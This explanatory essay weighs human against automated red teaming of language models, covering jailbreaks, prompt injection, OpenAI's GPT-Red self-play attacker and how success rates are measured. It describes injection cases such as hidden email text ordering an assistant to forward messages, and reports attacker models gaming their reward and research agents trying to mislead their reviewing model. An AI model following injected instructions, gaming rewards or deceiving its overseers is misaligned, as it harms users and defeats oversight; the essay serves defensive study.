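# Replacing human red teamers with automated attacker models: what is gained and what may be lost

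## What red teaming involves and which parts a model can take over

Red teaming an AI system means attacking it on purpose, with permission, to find its failures before anyone else does. The people who do this are called red teamers, and the model they attack is the target model. The term comes from computer security, where it still means breaking into networks, but its meaning in AI has narrowed. Staff of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that most people they talked to at the hacker convention DEF CON took "AI red-teaming" to mean writing prompts for a language model to see whether it would misbehave (CSET, 2024). AI models can now write such prompts too, and a model that writes and refines attacks on another model is called an attacker model.

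Most attacks in this field are jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user gets a model to produce something it should refuse, such as advice on self-harm or on making a weapon. A prompt injection makes a model follow instructions it should not trust. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a direct and an indirect form. In a direct injection, the user types text meant to override the instructions of the company that runs the service. In an indirect injection, the instruction is in a web page, file or other material that the model reads while working for an innocent user. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of an email with hidden text that tells an AI assistant to forward its owner's messages. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without picking a victim.

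### The five jobs

A red teaming exercise consists of five jobs: choosing what to look for, writing attacks, running them, judging the results, and deciding what to fix.

Red teaming starts with choosing what to test, before anyone types a prompt. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) advises starting from hypotheses about what could go wrong, who could be harmed and who could cause it. The answers depend on the product. For the language model GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs of power-seeking; for the image generator DALL-E 3, misinformation and bias in pictures mattered more. Someone also has to choose which version of the model to attack. Testing an early version without safeguards shows what the model is capable of, but the findings may be out of date by the time of release.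 In a structured exercise, these choices produce a set of scenarios, each a test situation with a fixed target, setting and attack goal.

Besides writing attacks, red teamers have to run them, which means sending each one to the target model and recording its response. This is tedious, and a single run proves little because language models answer partly at random. The organisers of a public contest at DEF CON in 2024 therefore required participants to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs.

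Then someone has to judge whether a response counts as a failure. This is simple for many prompt injections, where it's enough to check whether the model sent the private data, but harder for insults, stereotypes or bad advice, where reasonable people disagree.

Deciding what to fix is partly a policy decision. According to Ahmad and colleagues, staff must work out whether a finding breaks an existing rule and, if no rule covers it, whether to write one or change the model's behaviour. Red teamers testing GPT-4o's speech feature, for instance, found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. OpenAI decided that the assistant should use only its preset voices, and built safeguards and automated tests based on that rule.

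### Two experiments from 2022

Two papers from 2022 set the pattern for doing this work by hand and by machine.

Anthropic ran the large human exercise, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). It recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who made 38,961 attacks on language models of various sizes. Each worker picked a topic, wrote a short plan, and then talked with an AI assistant, usually for one to four exchanges, trying to make it say something harmful. At every exchange the assistant offered two responses and the worker marked the worse one. At the end the workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. The same person therefore chose the topic, wrote the attack, ran it and judged the result in a single sitting. The researchers did the fifth job, using the results to train safer models.

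About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and some, who earned more by finishing more tasks, repeatedly filled in the same template with different words. The researchers saw no attacks on the models' ability to write code, and the dataset also lacks a class of role-play attacks that succeeded in their own informal attempts. People often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. Three reviewers reread each of 1,000 conversations, and agreement among them and the original attacker was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 on a plain yes or no, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

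Earlier that year, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) had automated three of the five jobs. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model. Another copy of Gopher wrote the attacks, producing half a million distinct questions from a one-line prompt that asked for a list of questions to ask someone. The chatbot answered them all, and a smaller model classified each answer as offensive or inoffensive. About 3.7% of the answers, or 18,444, were offensive.

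People were still involved, though. Perez and colleagues chose to look for offensive language, and they trained the sorting model on existing conversations in which paid human adversaries had tried to provoke chatbots. In effect, the model learned what a failure looked like from the work of earlier red teamers. The paper presents the method as a complement to manual testing.

### Four kinds of automated attacker

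The automated attackers now in use differ in what they take in and what they give back.

The simplest automated test runs a fixed list of old attacks against a model and scores the results. Anthropic uses one such list from the security company Gray Swan, which selected 1,804 attacks that people had submitted to public competitions. The machine only runs attacks that people invented, and no new ones are added after the list closes. Anthropic warns that a model can do well against known patterns and still fall to new ones. Its own results for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, suggest the same. On the fixed list, an attacker with 15 tries had a 1.0% chance of success, while an attacker that had learned from earlier Claude models succeeded in 31 of 40 coding scenarios. The comparison is rough, since the learning attacker had 200 tries per scenario and had practised on those same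 scenarios.

An ordinary language model can be prompted to refine its attacks without any extra training. It receives a goal, a description of the setting, and the target model's latest response, then writes a new attack. This repeats until an attack works or the budget runs out. Wallace and colleagues tested how much the feedback helps. They had the same attacker model either make independent attempts and pick the best, or make an equal number of attempts in sequence, seeing each result before the next. The sequential version succeeded more often, and its lead tended to grow with the number of queries.

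Evolutionary search starts with a pool of scored attacks, selects high scorers more often, and varies them to produce a new pool. Perez and colleagues used a similar method. They showed their attacker model five earlier questions as examples and asked for more. They drew each example with a probability proportional to *e*^(*r*/0.1), where *r* is the sorting model's estimate, between 0 and 1, that the question had drawn an offensive answer. A question with a score of 0.9 was therefore about 55 times as likely to serve as an example as one with 0.5. The new questions provoked more offensive answers than the first half million and were about as varied.

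Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model itself. During training, the model writes attacks, receives a reward when one succeeds, and becomes more likely to write similar attacks. The trained model attacks better from its first try. Perez and colleagues pushed the share of offensive answers above 40% this way, but 78% of the questions then contained the same word because the attacker kept repeating one trick. They could keep its attacks more varied by penalizing it for drifting from its original style, but this made the attacks somewhat less successful. OpenAI's GPT-Red, described by Wallace and colleagues, was also trained with reinforcement learning, by attacking a varied set of models that were learning to resist it.

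In practice, some attackers combine these kinds. GPT-Red also refines its attempts against a live target, and Shade, the Gray Swan attacker that broke those 31 scenarios, combines search, reinforcement learning and insights from human red teamers. Other programs search for strings of characters, often meaningless to a reader, that make a particular model misbehave. Wallace and colleagues treat these programs as a separate family because they often need access to the target's internal workings and the strings they find work poorly on other models.

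### What an attack success rate counts

An attacker that makes thousands of attempts needs something to score them. A judge model does this by deciding whether each attack succeeded. A person or a short program that looks for certain words can also act as the judge. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats any judge as a function that takes the original request and the response and returns a 1 or a 0.

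The attack success rate is calculated by adding up the ones, but the literature uses the term carelessly. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) defines it as the share of all inputs that lead to a failure, which is a rate per attempt. In their experiment on refining, Wallace and colleagues counted the share of test cases in which at least one attack succeeded, which is a rate per scenario.

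Which of two attackers is better can depend on whether success is measured per attempt or per scenario. Suppose each attacker makes 100 attempts in each of ten scenarios. The first succeeds on all 100 attempts in one scenario and never in the others, so its success rate is 10% per attempt and 10% per scenario. The second succeeds once in every scenario, so its success rate is 1% per attempt and 100% per scenario.

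The two rates diverge nearly as far in real results. The system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models, long reports on their testing, give both. Shade made 200 attempts in each of the 40 coding scenarios. Against Claude Fable 5.1, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, and 78% of scenarios had at least one success. Against Claude Opus 5, the figures were 2.68% and 68%. Both sets of figures are for the models without Anthropic's extra filter against injections. Opus 5 looks more than three times as robust per attempt, though the two models are fairly close per scenario. The successes must have been concentrated in some scenarios. If all 40 had been equally hard, a 9.26% chance repeated 200 times would almost certainly have produced a success against Fable 5.1 in every one, yet nine had none.

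If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1% and *K* at 392, that chance is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because an earlier paper had compared its own jailbreak method, with 392 responses per request, to a rival method with one, and reported that its own did better, by 89% to 31%. They also put 160 plain requests, with no attack technique, to an older open model, Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up. For 83% of the requests, the judge scored at least one response as a success. The best of 17 published jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same model, under a similar but not identical judge.

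This matters for any comparison of human and automated red teamers, because an attacker model can make hundreds of attempts while a person makes a few, and the extra attempts raise its success rate per scenario. That rate is appropriate if the real attacker could retry unnoticed and so would need only one success. If defenders would spot the attacker after a few failures, the rate per attempt better describes the threat.

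Errors by the judge distort both rates. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for the simple case of one attempt per request. If a share *α* of attacks truly succeed, the expected reported rate is the judge's hit rate times *α*, plus its false-alarm rate times (1 − *α*). For example, a judge might be right 80% of the time on each of two target models that both truly fail half the time. If it makes more false alarms than misses on the first model and more misses than false alarms on the second, it can report failure rates of 60% and 46%, even though the true rates are the same.

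### From attacker to supervisor

Automation has reached the five jobs unevenly, and as it advances the person moves from doing the attack to overseeing it.

| Job | A red teamer working by hand | A person supervising an attacker model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to look for | Picks topics, and can change course halfway through | Fixes goals and rules before the run |
| Writing attacks | Composes each one | Reads a sample, if any |
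| Running them | Sends prompts and records responses | Sets the budget and watches for faults |
| Judging results | Reads every response | Sets the criteria and checks the judge model |
| Deciding what to fix | Argues from cases known at first hand | Works from rates, summaries and selected cases |

Running the tests was the easy part to automate. Free tools such as Inspect, from the UK government's AI Safety Institute, and Microsoft's PyRIT repeat prompts and collect the responses, and CSET found that they take the tedium out of testing. Users still have to decide which flaws to test for. Judging the results was also hard to automate. At the 2024 DEF CON contest, a team worked through the whole weekend to assess every report by hand.

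GPT-Red shows how much of this work a model had taken over by mid-2026. The attacker model writes the attacks, tests them and decides when one is ready. Its designers chose its possible goals, such as leaking private data or deleting a directory, and what it could alter, typically one tool response or a few unimportant files. An attacker model can earn its reward by cheating, for example by altering a part of the test that no real intruder could reach, so a mixture of ordinary programs and language models filters out attacks that break the rules. Even the fifth job is partly automated, because OpenAI uses the attacks to train its next model, which can reduce a weakness without anyone having read the attack that exposed it.

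OpenAI plans to expand its automated work alongside human red teaming, according to *GPT-Red* (2026), its public announcement of the system. Ahmad and colleagues had earlier hoped that automation would free people's time for the areas of highest value. But a growing part of the work left for people is supervisory control, the engineering term for monitoring a machine that does the task and stepping in when needed.

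Attacker models may miss failures that only people would find. An attacker model works within the goals and rules it has, and it learns only from what its judge model can recognise. A human red teamer who notices something odd during a conversation can drop the plan and investigate.

Supervisors may also lose the skill they need if they no longer attack models themselves. They have to notice when an attacker model keeps using a single trick, or when a judge model scores nonsense as success. To do that, they need to recognize a real attack, which red teamers have so far learned to do by attacking.

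## The case for letting models do the attacking

OpenAI's argument for automated red teaming is that people do the work well but can't do enough of it. When it announced GPT-Red in July 2026, OpenAI called human red teaming a critical part of its safety work but said that exercises take a long time to design and run, so developers learn of new failures slowly. It said an exercise also yields too few attacks, with too little variety, to train a model on.

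Attacker models produced far more attempts than people from the start. In the two experiments from 2022, the attacker model wrote about 13 questions for every attack the crowdworkers made. For GPT-5.6, released in mid-2026, OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on Nvidia's older A100 chip, or about 80 years on a single chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests. The search can also continue after release. OpenAI planned to run automated red teaming continuously while the public used GPT-5.6, and to reproduce, fix and retest any reported jailbreak.

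Automated red teaming is easier to repeat than human red teaming. A human contest held a year later draws different people, some of whom have studied the last one. With an attacker model, developers can test each new target under the same conditions and compare the attacker's success rates across model generations.

The savings come only after a large initial expense. According to Wallace and colleagues, training GPT-Red took roughly as much computing as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, making it the largest safety training run documented at the time. Once trained, GPT-Red can attack new models without a new team of people. It also spares people from composing harmful material, although Wallace and colleagues base their argument on cost and scale, not on reducing people's exposure to such material.

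OpenAI's main argument for automated attackers is their use in training. A model that resists a fixed list of attacks can still be vulnerable to new ones, so training requires a large supply of new attacks that get harder as the model improves.

### How GPT-Red trains

GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. It then learned through self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which models improve by competing with each other. Its opponents were a group of target models, called defenders because they were learning to resist. Each round has seven steps:

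1. The training program picks a setting, made up of a conversation, some files and one of the defenders. The user in the conversation might have asked the defender to research a topic on the web.
2. The program chooses where the attack will go, typically in one tool response such as a search result. It gives the attacker a goal, for instance to make the defender send a secret key to an outside address, and some information about the task.
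3. The attacker drafts attacks and tries them on the defender. After a try it may see everything the defender did, along with feedback from judge models. It submits one final attack, and the program discards the practice tries.
4. Automatic checks test whether the attack stays within the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The program inserts the attack and lets the defender continue its task from that point.
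6. The attacker earns a reward if the attack achieved its goal. The defender earns one for resisting and completing the user's original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models on the basis of these rewards.

A defender that didn't have to finish the task could score well by refusing to do anything. Jailbreaks have no such task, so a judge model instead scores how close the response comes to the most harmful possible answer. The attacker tries to raise that score and the defender tries to lower it.

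During training, the attacker's success rate rose, fell when the defenders learned to resist its current approach, and rose again when it found another. Simple attacks appeared early and more intricate ones only later. In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow class of attack. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained it against many defenders with different strengths, which rewarded it for finding each one's particular weakness. When they trained an early version against nine fixed models and replayed each successful attack on the other eight, many failed. They also tried training only the attacker, which became good mainly at beating the defender it had trained against.

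GPT-Red's skill carried over to settings outside its training. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents on practical tasks, had built an agent to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the live agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. On ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, an untrained GPT-5.5 with the same tools kept up with GPT-Red on the easy tasks but stalled on the hard ones. In a rerun of a 2025 contest, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers.

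### What the training did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct prompt injections, GPT-5.6 had one-sixth as many failures as the company's best production model from four months earlier. OpenAI had probably trained that earlier model against a weaker predecessor of GPT-Red, since it had been using such predecessors for about six months. GPT-5.6 failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injection attempts.

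The change is clearest in one class of direct injection, which GPT-Red's predecessors discovered and OpenAI's researchers had not seen before. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. OpenAI also checked whether GPT-5.6 had become harder to attack simply by doing less, and found no loss of ordinary capabilities.

To test indirect injections, Wallace and colleagues had GPT-Red attack successive models in the scenarios from the 2025 contest. Fewer than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6 succeeded, even without the safeguards that a finished product adds around the model. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in the collection that people had submitted to the contest.

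The 0.05% figure is impressive, but GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so the figure measures how well the model learned to resist GPT-Red and is weaker evidence of how well it would resist other attackers. A patient attacker could also get further than the figure suggests. At that rate, 1,000 independent tries would have a 39% chance of at least one success.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI also ran harder tests on material they had kept out of training: the most successful half of one set of GPT-Red's attacks, several whole datasets, and the entire field of coding agents. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks, depending on the test. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports that over 90% of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked against GPT-5 and fewer than 23% against GPT-5.6, which is a big improvement but still far from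 one in 2,000.

These before-and-after comparisons can't isolate GPT-Red's contribution, because OpenAI changed much else between models. A smaller experiment by Wallace and colleagues comes closer. They trained a small GPT-5-series model against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model working from a prompt, a fixed model that could also refine its attacks on the defender, and a model learning to attack through self-play. They then tested the defenders on direct injections held back from training. The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and became the most robust. This is good evidence that training against an attacker that keeps learning produces a more robust defender than training against a fixed one. The experiment had no human attackers, but it's hard to see how people could have filled that role, since the attacks have to keep pace with a model that changes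 throughout training.

### The argument from capability

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect that hiring more red teamers will do less and less to fix the shortage of attacks. Many jailbreaks work by outwitting the target, so their success should depend on how capable the attacker is relative to the target. If targets keep improving and people don't, human attacks will fail more and more often.

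To measure the effect, they had language models attack one another. The attackers were 22 open models whose safety training had been removed so that they would not refuse. The 29 targets included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Across more than 600 pairings, the attackers used four published jailbreak methods that imitate human tactics. Three of the methods use single messages, and the fourth is a multi-turn attack. Each pairing covered 50 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, with up to 25 attempts per request. A separate judge model scored the responses. A pairing's success rate is the share of the 50 requests on which at least one attempt worked, using whichever method did best.

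Panfilov and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. Suppose the attacker answers a share *a* of the questions correctly and the target a share *t*. The capability gap is then

δ = logit(*a*) − logit(*t*), where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

The logit stretches the two ends of the scale, so going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. For the typical target, the fitted relation is

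logit(success rate) = 1.73 δ − 0.79.

The attacker's success rate follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the capability gap between attacker and target. An attacker exactly as capable as its target succeeds on about 31% of requests. The rate rises towards 100% as the attacker becomes more capable than the target and falls towards zero as it becomes less capable.

The data support the general pattern fairly well. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its exam score (rank correlation above 0.84). A curve fitted only to targets from the open Qwen2.5 family also closely predicted the results for the most capable closed models. Attacking ability correlated more strongly with scores in social-science subjects than with scores in science and mathematics, perhaps because jailbreaking relies so much on persuasion.

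Panfilov and colleagues forecast how often a human red teamer would succeed by assigning the person a fixed exam score of 89.8%. The formula then gives a success rate of 64% against a target that scores 80%, and 11% against one that scores 95%. They conclude that manual red teaming will become substantially harder and that automated red teaming will be the key tool.

The forecast is much weaker than the data behind it. No person attacked anything in the study, and the 89.8% is an assumption. It's also doubtful that an exam score captures what makes someone good at this work. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people keep learning and can apply a trick that worked for one kind of harm to another, which a fixed score leaves out.

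A model's exam scores can also be a poor guide to how well it attacks or resists attacks. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their scores predicted, probably because of Meta's safety training. Among attackers, GPT-Red is an exception because it started from GPT-5.5 and became much better at attacking through specialised training. Panfilov and colleagues list this possibility among the limits of their approach.

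Still, an attacker that stays the same will plausibly do worse as its targets improve. This applies to attacker models too, which become outdated just as lists of attacks do. Automation helps because a developer can build each new attacker from its latest model. OpenAI did this with GPT-Red, and Wallace and colleagues expect each more robust GPT model to help train a stronger attacker.

### Automated repair

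Finding a failure is useful only if someone can then fix it, and models have begun to do the fixing too. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI agents on fixing ten known failures, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

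For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes, and received a score. It could then see the other agents' results and try again. The score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed, averaged over several benchmarks. A method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero, and methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count. The best methods closed 79% of the gap for prompt injection, 67% for jailbreaks and 26% for sycophancy.

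Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 researchers, each with at least a year in AI safety and a published paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to devise a method, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the best automated method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human.

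The human ideas didn't help the agents either. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from one human idea each and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this contest was uneven. The people submitted ideas without ever seeing how they performed, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and choosing the best of that many would make any competitor look stronger. The size of the lead depends on the comparison. On deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on average, against 20% for the average human proposal, but Anthropic describes Claude's best method as only 20% better than the best human one.

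In an earlier Anthropic experiment, two researchers could iterate over seven days on ways to use a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. They recovered 23% of the performance that weak supervision would otherwise lose. Claude raised this to 97% in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the gains then vanished in production.

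Both experiments support automating work that has a reliable score. They are much weaker evidence for automating red teaming as a whole, because someone had already discovered each of the ten failures, named it and built benchmarks to measure it. Chen and colleagues list unknown failures among the main problems for their approach, because an automated researcher has no score to improve without a benchmark. Red teamers often have to discover a failure before anyone can build a benchmark for it.

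The agents also needed monitoring. A monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods as involving cheating. In most of these cases, the agent reran an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the model that reviewed its proposals.

### How much human work the advocates would keep

Calls to remove people from red teaming altogether are hard to find. *TriPlay-RL* (2026), a paper on training models for safety through self-play, comes closest when it describes automated attacks as a way to replace expensive manual testing. But this is a passing description of the field's aim, not an argument that people have nothing left to find.

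Others who build or use automated attackers expect them to work with people. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes an attacker that can pursue any goal stated in ordinary language, and proposes studying next whether it helps human red teamers explore a wider range of behaviour. Two of the eight lessons in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's red team, are that automation helps to cover more of the possible risks and that the human element is crucial.

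OpenAI takes a similar position. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red's lead in the contest doesn't make it better than people at everything, since people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it never considers. GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn attacks and images, and OpenAI will have human testers keep covering those gaps, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026). The company also plans to continue testing by outside organisations alongside its own human red teaming.

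OpenAI's practice so far matches this. For GPT-6 Astra, a later and more capable model, OpenAI ran new rounds with its latest attacker models and checked that jailbreaks from earlier testing no longer worked. It also tested the model on difficult requests from human red teaming.

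## The case for keeping people on the attack

OpenAI keeps human testers partly because GPT-Red still has gaps, which better training might close. The fuller case for keeping people rests on four arguments: real attackers are inventive, harm depends on who suffers it, related models may miss the same things, and supervisors need to know how to attack. The first argument would weaken if attacker models became more inventive, but the other three depend less on how capable the models are.

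### Inventive attackers

Red teaming is supposed to show what a real attacker could do, and some real attackers are people who invent new methods. If attacker models mostly rework known methods, a test without human red teamers will make the target look safer than it is.

In 2024, OpenAI wrote that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. CSET later reviewed 23 red teaming resources and found that most of the testing tools ran a fixed series of prompts, which imitates a human attacker poorly. Tools with an attacker model come closer, but CSET considers creativity a fundamental red teaming skill and a weakness of generative AI.

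Training can also make an attacker less varied. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an open 14-billion-parameter model to attack a smaller one that was learning to refuse. The attacker's only reward was success. After each update it wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests, and Tava used a language model to place similar texts close together in a mathematical space. The share of variety that the attacker kept is

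retention = Σ *d*(*b*, now) / Σ *d*(*b*, before training),

where *d*(*b*) is the average distance between pairs of attacks written for request *b*.

Variety rose at first in two of the three runs, but after 24 updates the attacker retained only 61% to 63% of its original variety. Meanwhile, the share of requests on which its first attempt beat the original target rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. Someone tracking only the attack success rate would have seen the attacker keep improving and missed the loss of variety.

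Tava's models were small, and the attacker faced a single target. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red against many targets to avoid such narrowing. Their evidence that this worked is a replay test on an early version and their own reading of GPT-Red's attacks. They did not report a measurement like Tava's.

Supporters of automation can reply that machines also invent. GPT-Red's predecessors found a class of attack that was new to OpenAI's researchers, although Wallace and colleagues note that outside researchers discovered it independently at around the same time. Ghanem's *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which programs working without human help found 18 previously unknown flaws in real open-source software. A few inventive people might also be enough if machines build on their work. In an *MIT Technology Review*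 article that Fast Feed reposted, Will Douglas Heaven reports that OpenAI gives GPT-Red attacks that people invented and asks it to find all the variations.

A developer could settle the matter by hardening a model against everything its attacker model can find and then letting skilled people attack it. GPT-5.6's perfect record against the attacks from the 2025 contest doesn't settle it, because people wrote those attacks for earlier models and had no chance to adapt them.

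### Whose idea of harm

In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) argue that red teaming depends on value judgements as well as technical skill. Testers look for the harms they recognise, which depend on their language, where they live and what has happened to them. The staff who write a company's rules don't share the experience of all its users. An attacker model that works from those rules will miss any harms the staff left out, however many attempts it makes.

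Gillespie and colleagues at Microsoft Research draw on the history of social media. Platforms at first relied on their own engineers to judge harmful content, often by gut feeling, and underestimated harms to women, racial minorities and people with stigmatised sexual identities. The researchers see a similar risk in AI. OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts before releasing GPT-4, but most came from cybersecurity or from trust and safety, the field that handles abuse on online platforms. Gillespie and colleagues also doubt that anyone can fully automate judgements on contentious subjects while the public's ethical standards are shifting.

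*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) treats red teaming as an exercise in critical thinking that should also examine how an organisation governs a system and question the assumptions behind its design from the start. An attacker model that receives a finished target and a fixed goal is brought in too late to do this.

The social media history makes it plausible that attacker models miss harms, but the essay by Gillespie and colleagues reports no new experiment, so we can't tell from it how many they miss. Their argument also applies to poorly chosen human teams, since engineers with similar backgrounds could overlook the same harms as the model they instruct. It therefore supports recruiting people who know the harms first-hand, though Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking marginalised communities to explain their own marginalisation can become exploitative.

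The best reply is that models can also help choose the goals. OpenAI reported in 2024 that more capable models improved automated red teaming by brainstorming attack goals and judging success. For example, GPT-4T could suggest specific requests to test when asked to cover illicit advice. A model may also work in more languages than any one team speaks. But in OpenAI's example, someone had already named illicit advice as the problem. A fairer test would have a model list a product's possible harms in advance, then check how many of the failures local experts found were on the list.

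### What Microsoft and CSET are doing

In July 2026, Microsoft's AI Red Team announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA), which pays for outside expertise. Siva Kumar (2026), in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, writes that many of the highest-risk failures call for specialist knowledge, several languages or regional understanding that no single internal team can fully reproduce. The alliance combines gifts to 18 university labs on six continents with a network of specialists who can join Microsoft's red teaming directly.

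The labs include the Sociotechnical Safety Lab at the University of Washington, led by Emily Tseng (Pistorius, 2026), and New York University's Alignment Research Group, which studies longer-term risks from highly capable language models (NYU, 2026). Each university received $25,000 with no conditions. If all 18 labs received the same amount, the gifts totaled $450,000.

EXTRA is good evidence that Microsoft's red team thinks internal testing misses important failures, but it doesn't yet show what outsiders find. The announcement reports no findings, the gifts don't oblige anyone to attack a model, and some of the labs study how AI can help defenders. EXTRA also isn't a move away from automation, since Microsoft's PyRIT tool can set one AI system to attack another.

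CSET considers automation useful when an exercise has a clear scope. In its 2024 account of the DEF CON contest, CSET wrote that deciding what counts as a failure or a harm is often subjective and uncertain, and that organisations will probably still need experts in the field where they plan to use a model. Jessica Ji, a CSET analyst, told *MIT Technology Review* that GPT-Red's results looked very promising and that human expertise would still be very important. She added that it would be useful to know where human testing is most needed. CSET's advice is sensible as a general rule, but developers still have to work out which parts of an exercise need people.

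### Shared blind spots

GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, so its training may have been similar to that of the GPT models it attacks and used much of the same text. If so, it may be most likely to overlook the situations where its target is weak.

Ghanem sets out this argument mathematically for AI systems that write, defend and test software. The same reasoning applies to red teaming. Let *b*(*x*) be the chance that the target has a flaw in situation *x*, and *t*(*x*) the chance that the attacker misses that flaw if it exists. Averaged over all situations, the chance that a flaw exists and escapes is

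E[*b* · *t*] = E[*b*] · E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*).

The covariance, the last term, is positive when the attacker is more likely to miss flaws in the situations where the target is more likely to have them. Suppose half of all situations are easy and half are hard. The target has a flaw in 2% of the easy situations and 18% of the hard ones, and the attacker misses 10% of flaws in the easy situations and 50% in the hard ones. Averaged across all situations, the target's flaw rate is 10% and the attacker's miss rate is 30%. The attacker misses a flaw in 4.6% of situations, about one and a half times the 3% obtained by multiplying those averages.

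Ghanem also proposes measuring the effect by dividing the attacker's miss rate on the target's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws planted independently. A ratio of 1 means the attacker and target fail independently, and a higher ratio means they tend to fail together. In the example, the ratio is 46% divided by 30%, or about 1.5. Ghanem describes the claim that AI builders, defenders and testers fail together as a hypothesis that nobody has measured directly across all three roles.

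Most of the related evidence comes from models answering questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, even after allowing for chance agreement. Using an attacker model from another company may not help much. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

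*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. Those figures probably overstate how far the models share misconceptions, because each error is a forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always answered close to 50% would have almost perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

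Experiments with actual attacks are few and indirect. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) trained a small filter on prompt injections written by two Anthropic models. The filter also protected against attacks written by an OpenAI model and a Google model, neither of which was used in the training. This suggests that attacks from different companies' models have a good deal in common. It doesn't show whether an attacker model misses flaws in related models, because the test covers only the attacks that the models wrote, not those they missed.

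Dingeto and Leeney's check on their judge model comes closer to testing for shared blind spots. They took 178 attempts in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had been attacker, target and judge, and had GPT-5.4 judge them again. The two judges disagreed about harm in 14 cases, and in 11 of these GPT-5.4 rated the attempt harmful and Haiku did not. Shared blind spots could explain this pattern, but so could GPT-5.4 being a stricter judge.

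*A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) compared eight attacker models on two Llama targets. The two Llama attackers were among the three weakest, with success rates per test sample between 1.7% and 4.2%, while the best attacker reached 10% and 13%. Without results on other families of target, we cannot tell whether the Llama attackers were weak in general or only against other Llama models.

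However, GPT-Red was very good at breaking models related to it, including GPT-5.5. Similarity might even help an attacker predict which attacks will work on its target. But an attacker's successes don't show how many flaws it missed.

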